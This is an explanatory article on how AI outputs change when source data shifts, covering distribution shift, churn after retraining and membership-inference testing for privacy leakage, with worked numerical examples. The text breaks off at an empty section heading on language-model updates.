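# How AI outputs respond to changes in source data, and how to test for lost robustness and privacy leakage

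## Where data enters an AI system and what can change

Most current AI systems are based on machine learning rather than written-out rules. Engineers run a procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Those examples are data, and more data enters later when engineers update the model with newer records, the system looks up documents, and users type in questions. The term source data means any data on which a system's outputs depend, including all of these.

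When source data changes, accuracy can fall, individual answers can flip even if average accuracy doesn't change, and the system can reveal facts about people whose records it uses. These failures are easy to miss. When ordinary software breaks, it tends to crash or print an error, but according to the textbook chapter *Robust AI*, a machine-learning system often keeps running and produces wrong output.

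### The four entry points

A company might run a customer support assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a customer types a question, the system searches the company's documents, and a large language model writes a reply from the results. Once a month, engineers retrain the model on recent conversations. Airbnb runs a similar system. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 support staff judged the system's suggested replies, and the documents behind them, across more than 5,000 cases. The company fed those judgements back into the models that search and write. Updates had previously taken three months and now took weeks.

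Data first enters during training. The company's model probably began as a general language model that another developer trained on a very large body of text. If that developer removes a collection of books and retrains from scratch, every parameter may change. Any answer may change too, including answers unrelated to the books, even though the company's documents and its customers' questions stay the same.

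The monthly retraining is the second entry point, called updating. Engineers usually keep the current model and adjust its parameters on a batch of newer records, which is called fine-tuning. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) treats retraining and fine-tuning as differing mainly in scope and extent. The schedule depends on the product. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Machine Learning Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues) mentions daily updates for a news recommender and weekly ones for a product recommender. An update doesn't change the document store, but it changes parameters the model uses to answer every question, whatever the new records were about.

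In a retrieval system, changing the document store leaves the model's parameters unchanged and alters only the text the model receives with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They asked one model who held each of 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, first giving it a 2016 copy of Wikipedia to search and then a 2018 copy. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. With the wrong year's copy, it correctly named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders.

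Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, compared fine-tuning with retrieval on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, whose training data stopped in December 2023, and tested it on events from 2024 and 2025. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on simple questions about recent facts from 11% to 71%, but accuracy on pre-2024 facts fell from 46% to 35%. Retrieval reached 80% on the recent facts but only 11% on the old ones. Retrieval had not changed the weights, and the model still had the old knowledge, but the recent documents interfered with its answers. When Liu and colleagues had the model write down relevant past events before answering, and merged these with the retrieved facts on a timeline, it scored 50% on the historical questions.

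The last entry point is the input the system receives in use. The model and the document store stay fixed, so the system is the same snapshot (one fixed state of a system, with a given model, document collection and settings), but the cases it receives are now unlike those its builders had. For example, a Boston hospital changed its record-keeping software in 2008, and the code for "Heart Rate" went from 211 to 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, trained models on the older records to predict which intensive-care patients would die, then tested them on later ones. The worst-affected model's score fell by 0.29 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Grouping old and new codes under a single clinical concept cut the loss to 0.06, which suggests that most of it came from the change in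 record-keeping rather than from changes in the patients.

### Ordinary causes of change

Most changes of this kind are routine, and a new supplier is a common example. Ong and colleagues describe a model for reading retinal scans that performed worse on scans from types of scanner it wasn't trained on. They also show that exporting the same scan in a different file format changes the pixels enough to spoil a model's output. Coding schemes change too. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, new diagnosis codes introduced during the coronavirus pandemic hurt prediction models that hospitals had trained on the earlier codes.

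Sources can also be removed. If a publisher withdraws a manual from the support assistant's document store, the assistant can no longer retrieve it from that day. If the manual was also in the training data, it still influences the model's parameters until engineers retrain the model without it. Similarly, when a customer asks for a conversation to be deleted, engineers can quickly erase it from a database, but removing its influence from a trained model (unlearning) requires full retraining or an approximation of it.

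Data can also change over time, either gradually or suddenly. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* contrasts a gradual rise in life expectancy with the rapid drop in deaths from an infectious disease after a vaccination campaign. A single event can affect several entry points at different times. For example, a new refund policy changes the documents immediately, customers' questions within days, and the training records at the next monthly update.

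### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians describe these changes through probability distributions. Write *x* for an input and *y* for its correct answer or label. The data then has a joint distribution p(x, y), which splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution behind the data a model was built on and the one behind the data it now meets. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by the factor that moves:

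- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the case of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A lorry is still a lorry in the dark.
- **Label shift:** p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. After a billing error, refund requests triple, though people who want refunds word their messages as before.
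- **Concept shift:** p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. The company extends its return period from 14 days to 30, and the right answer to "Can I send this back after three weeks?" goes from no to yes.

The listed categories can overlap. Suppose the word "charged" appears in half of all refund requests and in 5% of other messages. When refund requests make up 10% of the mail, a message containing the word is a refund request 53% of the time. If they grow to 30% of the mail, the figure rises to 81%. The change in p(y) alone also changes p(y|x), so a model fitted to the old mix now underestimates the probability that a message is a refund request. Covariate shift and label shift can overlap as well. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) separates them by counting a change as covariate shift only if p(x|y) changes too.

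In practice, several kinds of shift probably occur together, as *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures. It also warns that a lack of visible differences between datasets doesn't prove that nothing has shifted. In the return-period example, customers' questions look the same before and after the policy change.

### Accuracy, sameness and privacy

A company that has just changed its data has three things to find out, and each needs its own test.

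To check whether the system is still accurate, testers need recent inputs and their correct answers. Robustness here means how well the system maintains its performance when the data shifts.

To check whether a system still gives the same answers after its data changes, testers run the old and new snapshots on identical inputs and compare the outputs. They don't need to know which answers are right. Suppose an assistant answered 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly last month and 900 this month, but 50 answers went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Its accuracy is the same, but customers asking at least 100 of those questions would get a different reply. The share of cases that differ is called churn. Some churn is due to chance, so testers also need a repeat run on unchanged data for comparison.

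Checking whether an AI system reveals anything about the people in its data requires a separate test from the other two. Testers need records they know were in the training data (members) and records they know were not (non-members). They can then check whether the system's outputs reveal which records are members. How much this matters depends on the dataset. GovTech Singapore's *Identifying Privacy Risks* uses the example of an HIV clinical trial, where confirming that someone's record is in the data discloses something about their health. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) observes that membership in a complete national census tells an attacker nothing, because everyone is in it.

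### Membership inference as a guessing game

Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game. A referee trains a model on a sample of records, then flips a coin to choose either a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The player sees the record, queries the model, and guesses whether the record was in the training set. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of a training procedure's outputs, limits how well any player can do.

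Most attacks compute a score for each record and guess "member" when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits the record. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss suggests membership, but only weakly, because some records are easy for any model. In one test on small photographs, Carlini and colleagues found that this attack was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. Their own attack, LiRA, corrects for easy records by training many extra models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group better explains the target model's loss on that record.

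Four measures describe how well an attack does:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all guesses that are right, usually with members and non-members in equal numbers.
- **Precision** is the share of "member" guesses that are right.
- **AUC** is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. As *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) explains, 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect detection.
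- **True-positive rate at a low false-positive rate** is the share of members the attack finds when the threshold is so strict that it wrongly flags only, say, 1% of non-members.

The last of these exists because averages can hide a serious leak. Imagine 1,000 members, 1,000 non-members and two attacks. Attack A gives 20 members a top score that no non-member receives, and scores everybody else at random. Each of Attack B's guesses has a 50.5% chance of being right, and no guess is more reliable than another.

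| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| AUC | 0.51 | 0.505 |
| Precision of the 20 strongest guesses | 100% | 50.5% |
| Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Attack A gets its 20 certain cases and half of the remaining 1,980 right, for a total of 1,010 out of 2,000. Its AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. Its accuracy and AUC are both barely better than random guessing, but it exposes 20 people with certainty, while Attack B exposes nobody.

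Real attacks show the same pattern. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran earlier methods, one with 59.4% accuracy found 0.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while another with only 53.5% accuracy found 2.2%. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), one attack at its strictest setting had a true-positive rate just 1.2 percentage points above its false-positive rate, but 93% of its "member" guesses were right. An attack can also have a higher overall score but less reliable guesses. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) ran LiRA against a 140-million-parameter language model and reached an AUC of 0.68, which sounds far more alarming than 0.51. Yet only 713 of the 1,000 records it scored highest were members, and extracting the text of even the easiest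 of those members with 90% confidence would have taken over 230,000 attempts.

False positives matter even more when members are rare. At a 1% false-positive rate, attack A flags about 30 members and 10 non-members, so its precision is 75%. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, precision at the same rates would be about 3%. High recall (another name for the true-positive rate) is not enough to make an attack useful because, as Jagielski and colleagues note, an attacker who answers "member" every time finds all the members but learns nothing.

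*LeakBoost* (2026) describes reporting at low false-positive rates as the convention in recent work and treats AUC as a supplement, although Hayes and colleagues still lead with AUC because it is easier to show across many experiments. Reporting both is safer. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), for example, reports that its attack on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.74 and found 12.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

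A model's exposure also depends heavily on which records the test covers. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested a loss-based attack on OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data. The attack performed no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.505 and 1% of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on the newer OLMo 2 models, using carefully matched members and non-members. The best attack averaged an AUC of 0.68. Much of the gap is due to the type of data. *CheckMIABench* used general pre-training text, and the best simple attack in *OLMo-Detect* also dropped to an AUC of about 0.6 on data from that stage of training. Curated mathematics problems, which the developers added later in training, were far easier to detect.

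## Why an unchanged model loses accuracy on changed inputs

A model's error rate is an average over the cases it receives. If those cases change, the average can rise even though the model stays the same.

### Expected loss under each kind of shift

Write *f* for the fixed model and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss on one case, meaning the penalty when the model outputs f(x) and the correct answer is y. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, the average loss is the error rate. The average loss on a particular input x is

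r(x) = Σ p(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y), summed over possible answers y

and the expected loss over the whole distribution is

R = Σ p(x) r(x), summed over inputs x

Both p(x) and p(y|x) can differ between the old data and the new. Testing on more of the old data gives a better estimate of R_old but doesn't reduce the gap between R_old and R_new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats this gap as a term added to the ordinary error from training on a limited sample.

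Covariate shift changes only p(x), the weights in the average. Suppose the customer support assistant answers 95% of English messages and 70% of Spanish messages correctly. With 90% of messages in English and the rest in Spanish, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. If Spanish messages grow to 40% of the total, accuracy falls to 85%, although the assistant is no worse at either language. A shift toward English would raise its accuracy.

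Label shift is easier to analyze when cases are grouped by their correct answer, y. The expected loss is then Σ p(y) L(y), where p(y) is the proportion of cases in group y and L(y) is their average loss. Label shift changes p(y) but not L(y).

Concept shift changes r(x) itself. In the return-policy example, an assistant that still applies the old 14-day rule is wrong about every return between day 15 and day 30. If those returns make up 8% of questions and the assistant used to get them all right, its accuracy falls by 8 percentage points even though customers' questions have not changed.

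### Reweighting old test results

Under covariate shift, testers can sometimes work out the new loss from old test cases. Since r(x) is the same before and after, they can multiply and divide by p_old(x):

R_new = Σ p_new(x) r(x) = Σ p_old(x) × [p_new(x)/p_old(x)] × r(x)

The ratio p_new(x)/p_old(x) is called the importance weight. Testers multiply the loss on each old test case by its weight and take the average. In the example above, a Spanish message has a weight of 0.40/0.10 = 4 and an English one has a weight of 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. Out of 1,000 old test cases, the 855 correct English answers count as 570 and the 70 correct Spanish answers count as 280. The total is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%, which is the correct accuracy for the new mix of messages. Engineers can use the same weights in training so that the model fits the cases that will be most common. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira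 described a version of this in 2000.

The formula works only if the old and new data overlap. If customers start writing in Portuguese and the old test set has no Portuguese messages, p_old(x) is zero for those messages and there are no cases to weight up. A very small overlap is not much better. By a common rule of thumb, a weighted sample is about as informative as (Σw)²/Σw² unweighted cases, where w is each case's weight. The 1,000 cases above are equivalent to 500. If only 1% of the old messages had been in Spanish, ten messages would each have a weight of 40, and the sample would be equivalent to about 61 cases.

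The formula also fails under concept shift, and the failure is harder to notice. After the change in return policy, customers ask the same questions as before, so every weight is 1 and the formula returns the old accuracy.

### When positive cases become rarer

Label shift can make a model much less useful without changing its accuracy. For example, a classifier that flags fraudulent messages for staff to check might have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of fraudulent messages, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of honest messages unflagged. The table shows its results on 1,000 messages as fraud becomes rarer.

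| | 20% fraudulent | 5% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 180/260 = 69% | 45/140 = 32% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Staff used to find fraud in about two out of three flagged messages, and now they find it in one out of three. A dashboard that tracked accuracy or AUC would not show this drop. AUC stays the same because it compares a random fraudulent message with a random honest one, and neither group has changed.

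The classifier's probabilities are now too high as well, but engineers can correct them if they know the new rate of fraud. They multiply the classifier's odds by the ratio of the new odds of fraud to the old odds. Here that ratio is (0.05/0.95)/(0.20/0.80) = 0.21, so a message that the classifier scored at 50% should score about 17%. This works only if the old probabilities were accurate and fraudulent messages still look the way they did. If fraudsters change their wording, the sensitivity changes too.

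### Features that work only in the original source

Reweighting explains how a model's existing weaknesses come to matter more, but not why the model has them. Sometimes the model had too few training examples of certain inputs. Training also makes use of any feature that predicts the answer in the training data, even if it predicts the answer nowhere else. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A model trained on these photographs may label any animal on grass as a cow.

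The same thing happens with records that come from several places. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a 2018 study of pneumonia detection, which found that performance varied between hospitals and that models could use hospital-specific information. If one hospital treats more pneumonia patients than another, a model can lower its training loss by identifying the hospital where an X-ray was taken. The hospital is no longer a reliable predictor if the hospitals' pneumonia rates change.

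In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with text classifiers. Each of their three main datasets mixed two sources, and the tasks were to detect drug abuse in clinical notes, predict deaths from hospital records and detect hate speech. They used equal class and source sizes, and sampled the training data so that about 80% of cases from one source were positive, compared with about 20% from the other. Then they reversed this relationship in the test data and kept everything else balanced. A classifier that relied only on the source would be about 80% accurate before the reversal and 20% accurate after it.

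The real classifiers did use the source. After the reversal, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 83% for drug abuse, 37% for deaths and 51% for hate speech. Tan and colleagues found that stopping training at a different point would not have helped, because performance on the reversed data never came close to performance on the original mix. Discarding training records until the source no longer predicted the label helped most, raising the three figures to 87%, 47% and 61%. On average, this worked better than a range of more elaborate algorithms designed to ignore the source. The gain was still modest, and the method requires engineers to know which source matters.

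Ordinary testing can't show which features a model relies on if they all work on the old data. Suppose the wording of a note and the hospital's abbreviations predict drug abuse equally well. One model may rely on the wording and another on the abbreviations, and both get the same score until the abbreviations change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. Several different models can fit the training data and get the same test score, so accidents such as the random starting values of the parameters help determine which one the engineers get. Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier five times with different random seeds. Its score on the shifted mix of data varied considerably from run to run, and its score on the original mix didn't predict it well.

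### A hospital changes its record system

In those experiments the researchers created the shift themselves. Nestor and colleagues studied the effect of a real shift, at the Boston hospital that replaced its record software in 2008. They used the first intensive-care stays of 21,877 patients between 2001 and 2012. Their models used basic demographic details and 181 types of measurement taken in the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care, which 7.4% did. The models also predicted whether the patient would stay for more than three days.

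The study compared training once on data from 2001–2002, retraining every year on the previous year's data, and retraining every year on all data so far. The figures below come from the third schedule, so they don't track one unchanged model over a decade, but each model was fixed while it was tested on the following year. AUC here measures how well a model separates patients who died from patients who survived. The drop is the difference between the first test year and the worst later one.

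| Model | Average AUC, raw codes | Average AUC, grouped codes | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

When the codes changed, the columns that the models had learned to use went blank, and the readings appeared in columns that had been blank throughout training. In the old columns, a patient with a valid heart-rate reading looked the same as one whose heart rate nobody had taken. This is an example of the no-overlap problem, and no weighting of the old records could have fixed it. Even with retraining, GRU-D, which is built to handle missing values, only began to recover after about two years of new data, and most of the models were slower.

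The researchers reduced the loss by using expert knowledge to sort the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts. Automatic methods did less well. Compressing the columns statistically gave worse results than the raw codes, and grouping codes by their written descriptions helped only some of the models. Even with the expert grouping, the LSTM still had a drop of 0.13. The study covers only one hospital and two fairly easy prediction tasks.

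A standard test would have missed much of this loss. When Nestor and colleagues shuffled all the years together before splitting them into training and test sets, the random forest scored 0.82 on raw codes, compared with an average of 0.76 when they tested it in date order. With grouped codes, the gap almost disappeared (0.86 against 0.85). Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, which tested models that predict road users' movements. The models' main error rose by about 20% on one deliberately held-out shift, compared with 0.4% on a random split.

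### Does accuracy on old data predict accuracy on new data?

Engineers usually choose between models by comparing their scores on data like the training data. For some years, the evidence seemed to support this practice. In 2019, models lost accuracy when researchers tested them on new images collected for ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark. But Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that models that did better on the old distribution generally also did better on the new one. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because a plot of new accuracy against old accuracy is close to a straight line after suitable rescaling.

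*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reported early exceptions. On images of tissue from different hospitals, some models with higher accuracy on the new data had lower accuracy on the old. The paper also reported inverse patterns, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, made a broader case against relying on the line. In their most striking example, they trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormal finding, using X-rays from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the old and new X-rays was 0.86. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of the new X-rays that minimised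 this correlation. On a subset of 55,000, more than three-quarters of the new X-rays, it was −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the old X-rays tended to have lower accuracy on these.

A pattern can reverse on most of the data and still hold overall. For example, two models might be tested on 1,000 new cases. In a group of 770 cases, model A gets 539 right and model B gets 562. In the other 230, A gets 225 right and B gets 150. Model A gets more right overall, 764 to 712, even though B is more accurate on the group that makes up 77% of the cases.

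Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on others, because anyone who searches through enough subsets will find a bad one. The result held even when the two groups had entirely different architectures. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so hard or mislabelled images alone don't explain the effect. The size of the subset varied a lot between datasets. With a cut-off of −0.3, it was about half of a collection of online comments but only 6% of a set of drawings and photographs.

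It is unclear whether these subsets correspond to anything a hospital would recognise. The X-ray subset differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in how common certain chest conditions were, but some of the differences were small. Most of the other datasets had no information to check. The search shows that a good average can hide a large group of cases on which the usual way of choosing a model backfires, but a tester can't use it to identify those cases in advance.

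Researchers also disagree about why the line appears so often. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks don't contain the harmful kind of shift, in which a misleading feature stops working. If so, a model can do well on them without being robust to that shift. Tan and colleagues built the shift into their tests and found that accuracy depended much more predictably on its size. As the link between source and label moved away from its value in training, accuracy on the worst group changed almost linearly, and a straight line explained between 86% and 97% of the variation in their three main datasets. So a tester who knows which feature is likely to stop working can learn more by varying it than by measuring old accuracy more precisely.

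### Large language models and newer material

Much of this evidence comes from fairly small models trained for one task. Large language models are trained on far more varied data, so it is harder to tell which inputs are new to them. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested models trained on both images and text, accuracy on the old and new data stayed positively correlated even on the difficult subsets. But they warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because the models' training data may have included the public test images.

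One way to avoid this problem is to test models on material published after their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data stops. On several tasks, recent models show little or no loss on such material. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict how American households would answer survey questions about their spending, work and expectations. It found no large systematic change in performance on numerical predictions for data released after 16 February 2026, which was later than most of the models' cutoffs. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions based on sources from after their cutoff. This is weak evidence about the newest models, because GPT-5.4 had only three such questions. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs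 on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found no visible decline on recent exams.

In these tasks, the inputs were new, but the relationship between input and answer had probably changed little. A new medical exam mostly tests established medicine, and Huang and colleagues included each household's history and current economic conditions in the prompt.

Models do much worse when the answer itself has changed. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German laws amended after November 2024 for *Asking For An Old Friend*. In one, a tenant emails an objection to the termination of a lease. Before January 2025 the law required a signed letter, but since then an email has been enough. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 24%. Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have got about half of those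 right. When the researchers supplied the relevant law as it stood on the date in question, the same models got 83% to 87% right.

Those are older models, chosen because their training data ended before the amendments. The study has no matching set of questions about unchanged laws, so some of the improvement may come from having any legal text to read. But the answers from memory applied the correct version of the law only 14% and 5% of the time, which suggests that outdated knowledge is a large part of the problem. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *LLMLagBench* that a model may mix outdated facts into its reasoning without the user noticing.

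Models also do worse on forecasting questions after their cutoff, but for a different reason. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions settled before their cutoff than on later ones. A model may be remembering the earlier outcomes, so its lower score on the later questions is probably the better measure of how well it forecasts. The ranking of models also changed, with a correlation of only 0.53 between their ranking on all 208 questions and their ranking on the 94 that none could have seen. *WorldReasoner* (2026) reports a similar drop after the cutoff for models forecasting without a search tool.

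Leaked test questions can also make a model appear to lose accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. Giving those questions zero credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the models' ranking. If such a model scores lower on new questions, the drop may come from its inflated old score rather than from the new data.

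## Why retraining on changed data alters individual answers

After the support assistant's monthly retraining, a customer who repeats an old question may get a different answer, even if none of the new conversations had anything to do with it. (Answers can also change without retraining, when the documents a system searches change.)

### Churn and negative flips

As a formula, the churn between two models A and B on n test inputs is:

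churn(A, B) = (1/n) Σ 1[A(xᵢ) ≠ B(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match. The models' accuracy only loosely limits how often their answers differ. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two yes-or-no classifiers, A with 90% accuracy and B with 91%. In the best case, B is right on every case that A gets right, plus another 1%, so they disagree on 1% of cases. In the worst case, they never make a mistake on the same input, so they disagree on the 10% that A gets wrong and the 9% that B gets wrong, 19% in total.

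Churn between two models is at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum of the two. The upper limit holds because two models that disagree can't both be right, so every disagreement involves at least one error. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove this limit in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*.

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips. In the worst case above, 10% of cases change from wrong to right and 9% from right to wrong, but a reader of the release notes would see only a one-point gain in accuracy.

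Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides negative flips by all test cases, which gives 9% in this example. Other researchers divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 10%. The gap is much larger when the old model was often wrong.

Churn also includes changes from one wrong answer to another. These don't affect accuracy, but in *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue for counting them because users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake.

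### Why a refitted model answers differently

The simplest cause is that removing a single record can change an answer. Suppose a classifier labels a message as a refund request if more than half of the most similar past messages were refund requests. If 11 of 21 similar messages were refund requests, the message gets the label. If a customer has one of those 11 deleted, the count becomes 10 out of 20 and the message loses the label. A message with 20 refund requests among its 21 similar messages would keep its label after the same deletion.

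Watson-Daniels and colleagues use a standard definition of a single record's influence. A training procedure is β-stable if replacing any one training record changes the model's score on any input by at most β. One replacement can therefore flip the answer only for inputs whose scores lie within β of the cut-off. After k replacements the limit is kβ, which is too loose to be informative for an update with thousands of records. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that when the margins between classes are small, a slight shift in the boundary can overturn even confident answers.

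Another cause is underspecification, described by D'Amour and colleagues, in which many different models fit the same data almost equally well. A small change in the data can make training produce a different one of these models. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested this on income, credit and mortgage data. They trained a group of similarly accurate models on the old data, marked the test cases on which any of them disagreed, and then updated the data. They had already marked 73% to 85% of the cases whose predictions flipped when the update added the last 5% of the records, and 47% to 68% of those that flipped when it doubled the training set. So most of the answers that a small update changes are probably ones on which similarly accurate models already disagreed.

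The last cause is chance. Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the records in a random order. The hardware adds to this, because graphics processors may add up long lists of numbers in a varying order, and rounding depends on the order. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured these effects by repeatedly training an image classifier with about 92% accuracy on identical data:

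| What they held constant | Churn on ordinary processors (CPUs) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0% |
| Order of the data | 7.9% |
| Starting values | 5.7% |
| Both | 0.0% |

On graphics processors, churn was still 3.7% with both held constant.

Tiny differences matter this much because training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one starting weight in an image classifier by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 10 percentage points, although both were about 90% accurate by the end of training. Models trained from completely different starting values disagreed on 10.7% of images, and across many runs, the tiny change to one weight caused nearly as much variation.

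Removing one record from the training data slightly disturbs the calculation, and training can amplify that disturbance whatever the record contained. This makes it hard to attribute a changed answer to a particular record's content. Retraining with the same random seed does not solve the problem, although engineers sometimes assume that any remaining difference then comes from the data.

### The no-change control

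To separate the effect of new data from chance, testers can train several models on the old data and several on the new, changing the random seed each time and keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. All the models then answer the same test questions. With five models in each group, there are 10 pairs within the old group, 10 within the new group and 25 pairs across the groups. The useful number is the excess:

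excess = average churn across groups − average churn within groups

The within-group figure is the mean of churn within the old group and churn within the new group. If both are 8% and churn across groups is 11%, the excess is 3 percentage points. A tester who compared only one old model with one new model would probably attribute all 11% to the change in data.

For a yes-or-no question, the excess is the square of the change in the probability of a yes. Let p be the probability that a model trained on the old data answers yes, and q the probability for a model trained on the new data. Two old models disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two new ones with probability 2q(1 − q), and one of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)². For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, churn is 18% between two old models, 32% between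 two new ones, and 74% between one of each. The excess is 49 percentage points, which equals 0.7².

An excess of 3 points could therefore mean that 3% of questions went from a certain yes to a certain no, or that the probability of a yes moved by 50 points on 12% of them, so the excess doesn't necessarily equal the share of answers that the new data changed. Testers can find out which happened by looking at the questions one at a time.

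Each model appears in five of the 25 pairs across groups, so the pairs are not independent measurements. A safer check is to shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among the ten models and recalculate the excess. There are 126 ways to split ten models into two groups of five, so the true split would give the largest excess by chance 1 time in 126. With three models per group, there are only ten possible splits, which is too few for a convincing result.

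### Churn in conventional models

In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained small neural networks to classify molecules and materials on nine datasets. For each dataset, they drew ten random samples from the same pool of training records, trained a model on each, and compared all 45 pairs of models. Any two samples shared about 40% of the pool's records. Across the datasets, two models differed in accuracy by an average of only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but they disagreed on an average of 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases.

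The disagreements were often concentrated in the rarer class. In one dataset where 30% of molecules were positive, churn was 25% for the positive molecules and 8% for the negative ones. More training data reduced churn only slightly, from 18% with 200 molecules to 16% with 968 on the dataset studied most closely.

These samples differ from each other more than most real updates would. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found churn of 4.2% to 5.8% for standard networks when they doubled the training set, and 0.7% to 2.9% when they added the last 5% of the records. Some of this churn is due to chance, so the effect of the added data is smaller than these figures.

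Negative flips also occur when new data clearly improves a model. Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per category for an ImageNet classifier. Its error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but its answers for 4.0% of the test images went from right to wrong.

### Language-model updates

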